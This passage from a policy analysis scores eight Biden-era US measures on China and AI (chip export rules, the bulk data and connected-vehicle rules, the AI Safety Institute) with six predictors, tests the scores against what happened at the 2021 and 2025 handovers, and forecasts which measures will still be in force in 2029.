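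Compromise seems to have the opposite effect on laws. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress amended significant laws sooner when they came from diverse coalitions than when they came from strong, unified ones. This need not contradict Thrower, because amending a law is different from revoking an order. A compromise can be too popular to repeal and still leave most of its supporters wanting to change something. The 1260H list fits this description, since Congress added a ban on Pentagon contracts about three years after creating the list.

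Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked all 2,059 federal programmes set up between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes shrank, changed or ended more often after control of Congress passed from one party to the other.

Agencies are also less permanent than people tend to assume. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis applied survival models to agencies created between 1946 and 1997. They found that the risk of termination peaked about five years after an agency's founding and was lower under divided government. Lewis's earlier work found that agencies with a basis in statute and some insulation from politics were more likely to survive.

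*Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to explain why some presidential decisions outlast the president who made them. A group too weak to win in Congress may get the policy it wants from a sympathetic president. Once the policy is in place, opposition may soften, and the next president has less reason to reverse it. Whether this happens depends on the power of the interest groups on each side.

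### Six predictors

These studies suggest looking at a measure's legal basis, supporters, agency and opponents. Measures against China need two more predictors, because a president can trade them to Beijing and because some become closely associated with the president who introduced them. A measure should be more likely to last if it meets these conditions:

- **Statute:** Congress requires the measure and does not merely allow it.
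- **Parties:** leading members of both parties supported it when it began.
- **Agency:** the office in charge has enough staff and money to run it.
- **Opponents:** no well-organised American group loses much from it.
- **Beijing:** China would give little in return for its removal.
- **President:** people do not associate it with one president.

Thrower's result on divided government does not help explain what happened in 2025, because Republicans controlled the House when Biden's administration began each of the eight measures tested below. These include the AI safety order that Trump revoked within hours of taking office.

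### Rules on cars, data and older chips

Three of these eight measures concern AI less directly than the chip controls do. The connected-vehicle rule, which BIS published on 16 January 2025, keeps Chinese and Russian automated driving software out of American passenger cars, along with software and parts from those countries that connect a car to outside networks. BIS feared that foreign suppliers could collect data on drivers or take control of cars remotely.

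The ban applies to software from model year 2027 and to connection hardware from model year 2030. Carmakers under Chinese control may not sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there. On his first day back in office, Trump told Commerce to review the rule and consider similar ones for other products. Commerce kept the rule. But in January 2026 Trump said he would welcome Chinese car factories. The next month Reuters reported that officials had shelved a proposed ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses before a planned summit with Xi.

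The bulk data rule limits Chinese access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans, which a foreign government could use to train AI models or find people to blackmail. It also covers Russia, Iran and three other countries. The rule sets a threshold for each type of data, such as genomes of more than 100 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices or health records of more than 10,000 people. Companies may not sell data above these thresholds to buyers from the six countries. They can still make most ordinary business deals that would expose the data, such as hiring a Chinese supplier, if they meet security conditions. The Justice Department issued the rule in the last weeks of Biden's term. It took effect in April 2025 under Trump, whose Justice Department gave companies three months before enforcing it fully.

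The legacy-chip case concerns older kinds of chips used in cars and household appliances. Biden's trade representative opened it on 23 December 2024 under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. Exactly a year later, Trump's trade representative ruled against China and announced a tariff, but set the rate at zero until June 2027.

### The handover of January 2025

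Suppose we give a measure one point for each condition it met in January 2025, and predict that it will last if it has at least four points.

| Measure | Statute | Parties | Agency | Opponents | Beijing | President | Points | What happened under Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | He kept it, and Congress put it into statute |
| Bulk data rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | He kept it |
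| Connected-vehicle rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | He kept it |
| Foundry rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | **Wrong:** BIS kept and tightened it |
| Legacy-chip tariff case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | **Half wrong:** the case went ahead, with a tariff of zero |
| AI Safety Institute | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | **Wrong:** Commerce kept it under a new name |
| Executive Order 14110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | He revoked it |
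| AI Diffusion Rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | BIS abandoned most of it |

The forecasts were right for five measures, wrong for two and half wrong for the eighth, the legacy-chip measure. Congress had not required any of the eight, so the table cannot show whether requiring a measure by statute helps it survive a new president.

The best single predictor of survival was a lack of organised American opponents. All five measures without such opponents lasted. Of the three with them, two ended and the third has so far cost importers nothing. Republicans had campaigned on repealing Executive Order 14110, with support from some venture capitalists and technology trade groups. Nvidia and the large cloud companies fought the Diffusion Rule. By contrast, chip manufacturers had asked for the kind of help BIS offered in the foundry rule, and American carmakers benefit from a rule that keeps out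 Chinese rivals.

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* notes that outgoing presidents may use executive orders to settle a policy if they expect their successor to disagree. Biden's officials also used regulations, and the ones BIS published in his last week allow a fairly clean comparison. BIS published the Diffusion Rule a day before the foundry and connected-vehicle rules. It was the only one of the three that powerful American companies opposed, and the only one that did not survive.

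Both wrong forecasts underestimated the chances of measures that were easy to keep. The foundry rule lost a point because Beijing would have liked it repealed, but few people outside the industry had heard of it, and Trump had no need to offer its repeal while he could offer Nvidia's chips. The AI Safety Institute had a small budget and a name that his officials disliked. Changing the name was easier than closing a unit that developers were willing to work with.

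### The handover of January 2021

The same points predict Biden's decisions rather badly.

| Measure from Trump's first term | Points | Main strengths or weaknesses | What Biden did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H list | 6 | Congress had just required it, over Trump's veto | He kept it |
| Ban on shares in Chinese military companies | 3 | Both parties supported it, but index funds disliked it and it was closely tied to Trump | **Half wrong:** he replaced it with his own ban |
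| Export limits on Huawei | 2 | Both parties supported them, but American suppliers wanted sales and Beijing wanted relief | **Wrong:** he kept them |
| Tariffs on Chinese goods | 1 | Importers opposed them, and they were Trump's best-known China policy | **Wrong:** he kept most and later raised some |
| Bans on TikTok and WeChat | 0 | Users had sued, and courts had blocked the bans | He revoked them in June 2021 |

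Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods are the clearest case of a measure that survived despite signs that it would not. Importers had organised against them and Biden had criticised them as a candidate, yet his officials kept almost all of them and in 2024 doubled the rate on Chinese chips to 50%. Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai, gave one reason in March 2021, when she said that no negotiator walks away from leverage.

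Tai's remark points to a flaw in the predictor about Beijing. If China badly wants a measure gone, a president can get something for removing it, and so should not remove it for nothing. A measure with high bargaining value may therefore stay in law for years while officials suspend or soften it. Trump's officials have done this with the Affiliates Rule and the legacy-chip tariff. Biden gave up much less in his talks with Beijing, so bargaining value probably matters mostly under a president who wants a deal.

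TikTok's later history shows that a statute can have little effect if the president chooses not to enforce it. In April 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities in both parties, that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction until a sale of the American business closed in January 2026.

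### Agreements with Beijing

Understandings between the American and Chinese governments meet few of the six conditions. They held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden gave up little by agreeing, since his administration had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in control of American nuclear weapons.

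An export rule stays in force if a new president ignores it, but a dialogue ends. The Geneva talks lapsed without anyone having to cancel them. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Sullivan as saying he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

Officials in both capitals changed their minds in the spring of 2026 because they were alarmed by what Claude Mythos could do. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China said that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). In early September, Chen of Reuters wrote that Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, and that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks.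 Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent gave the most specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that the leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the promise is less formal. Voice of America noted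 that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and neither government has said what counts as "major".

Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The leaders talked about AI even though BIS had announced its limits on remote access three days before they met. Biden had also sent officials to Geneva while tightening the chip controls, so talks do not seem to depend on easing the controls.

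AI safety returned as a subject under Trump because of a new model, not because of anything Biden had signed. Two years passed between the Geneva talks and the agreement to start new ones, which is a long time in AI. If a crisis had occurred during that period, the two governments would have had no working channel for dealing with it.

### How far to trust the predictors

The six conditions score 8 out of 13 across both handovers, with half a point for each half-wrong forecast. Guessing that every measure would last would have scored 9, missing only the TikTok and WeChat bans, Executive Order 14110 and the Diffusion Rule. It is therefore sensible to assume at first that a China measure will stay in law. The conditions are more useful for identifying the few measures in real danger.

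Thirteen cases are too few to establish much, and the points are a matter of judgement. If BIS had enough staff to run the foundry rule, that rule gets a fourth point and its forecast becomes correct. The connected-vehicle rule would lose a point, making its forecast wrong, if Beijing cared a good deal about selling cars in America. Hindsight may also make the Diffusion Rule's opponents seem stronger than they looked that January.

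A more serious problem is that both handovers that have tested these measures involved Trump. In 2021 Biden chose which of Trump's policies to keep, and in 2025 Trump chose which of Biden's to keep, many of which built on his own. Some of the continuity may therefore show only that Trump's views had not changed. The connected-vehicle rule, for example, relies on an emergency that he declared in 2019.

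The new president's own aims probably matter more than any of the six conditions. Biden kept the Huawei limits and the tariffs despite opposition because he also wanted to restrain China. Trump kept AI testing once he saw it as a security issue. A forecaster in 2026 cannot know the next president's aims, because that president will not be elected until November 2028.

### Forecasts for the next handover

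Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from being elected again. The table gives the estimated chance that each measure will be in force on 31 December 2029, near the end of the new president's first year. The percentages are judgments that start from the high survival rate in 2021 and 2025 and allow for each measure's weaknesses.

| Measure | Chance | Main reason | What would prove the forecast wrong |
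|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment programme | 95% | Congress requires it, and investors are divided | Congress repeals it, or the Treasury stops banning any AI deals |
| Licence requirement for the best AI chips and chipmaking tools | 95% | Both presidents kept it, and both parties support it | BIS lets China buy the best American AI chips without a licence |
| 1260H list | 90% | The 2021 act ordered a list every year until the end of 2030 | The Pentagon publishes no list in 2028 or 2029 |
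| Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List | 90% | Removal takes a unanimous vote | BIS removes either company |
| Federal testing of frontier models | 85% | It is cheap, and developers accept it | No federal body has testing agreements with leading American developers |
| Bulk data rule | 85% | It has few organised opponents | The Justice Department withdraws it, or its legal basis lapses |
| Connected-vehicle rule | 75% | American carmakers benefit, but Trump may trade it for Chinese factories | Commerce lets Chinese-controlled carmakers sell connected cars freely |
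| Limits on remote access to chips | 70% | Both parties support them, but the rule is new and untested | Large rentals to Chinese companies abroad need no licence |
| Official US–China talks on AI | 55% | Both governments fear AI incidents, but no law requires talks | The governments hold no official AI talks in 2029 |
| CAISI as a separate unit | 45% | It has no statute and little money | The unit still exists, under any name |
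| Legacy-chip tariff above zero | 45% | The rate is due to rise in 2027, but importers object and Beijing may bargain | Importers are paying the tariff |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200 | 40% | BIS can change its policy overnight | BIS still reviews H200 sales to China case by case |
| Affiliates Rule | 30% | Beijing has already obtained two suspensions | BIS is enforcing the 50% test |
| 25% charge on H200 sales | 25% | The legal case for it is weak, and it is Trump's own idea | The government still collects it |
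| "Super intelligence" as the official term | 20% | Only Trump's order requires it | Federal agencies still have to use it |

If these percentages are about right, three or four of the fifteen forecasts should turn out wrong. If one is wrong, others may be too, because some of the measures depend on each other.

The bulk data and connected-vehicle rules both depend on the national emergency over foreign technology that Trump declared in May 2019. The new president will have to decide by mid-May 2029 whether to renew it. Letting it lapse would undermine both rules even if no one repealed them. A lapse is unlikely, since Trump and Biden have both renewed the emergency, but Congress could remove the risk by passing a statute to authorize the rules, as it did for outbound investment.

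CAISI will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. In Carpenter and Lewis's data, agencies are at greatest risk at that age. CAISI's testing is more likely to survive than the agency itself, because the NSA or a new office could take over the work. If the House bill to establish CAISI in law passed, the agency's chance of survival would rise to perhaps 80%.

The fate of the H200 licensing policy is hard to forecast. A new president might reverse it because it is closely associated with Trump and most of Congress seems to dislike it. But the chip will be about six years old by the end of 2029, so even a president who wants to be tough on China might see little point in blocking its sale. BIS might even drop the licence requirement, which would end case-by-case review by making sales easier. How the next president treats the best chips of 2029 will be a better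 guide to policy.

The winner's party matters most for the measures in the lower half of the table. Thrower's work suggests that a Democrat would be more likely than a Republican to revoke Trump's orders. A Democrat would have particular reason to drop the 25% charge and the new name for AI, while a Republican who owed the nomination to Trump might keep both. The party should matter much less for outbound investment and the core chip controls.

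The defence bill that Congress is about to consider could also change these estimates within weeks. If it passed with a requirement to track exported chips, that requirement would become one of the measures more likely to survive, although the TikTok case shows that a president can still decline to enforce a law. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the truce suspending the Affiliates Rule expires in January. If they make a longer deal, the rule's chances will fall well below 30%.
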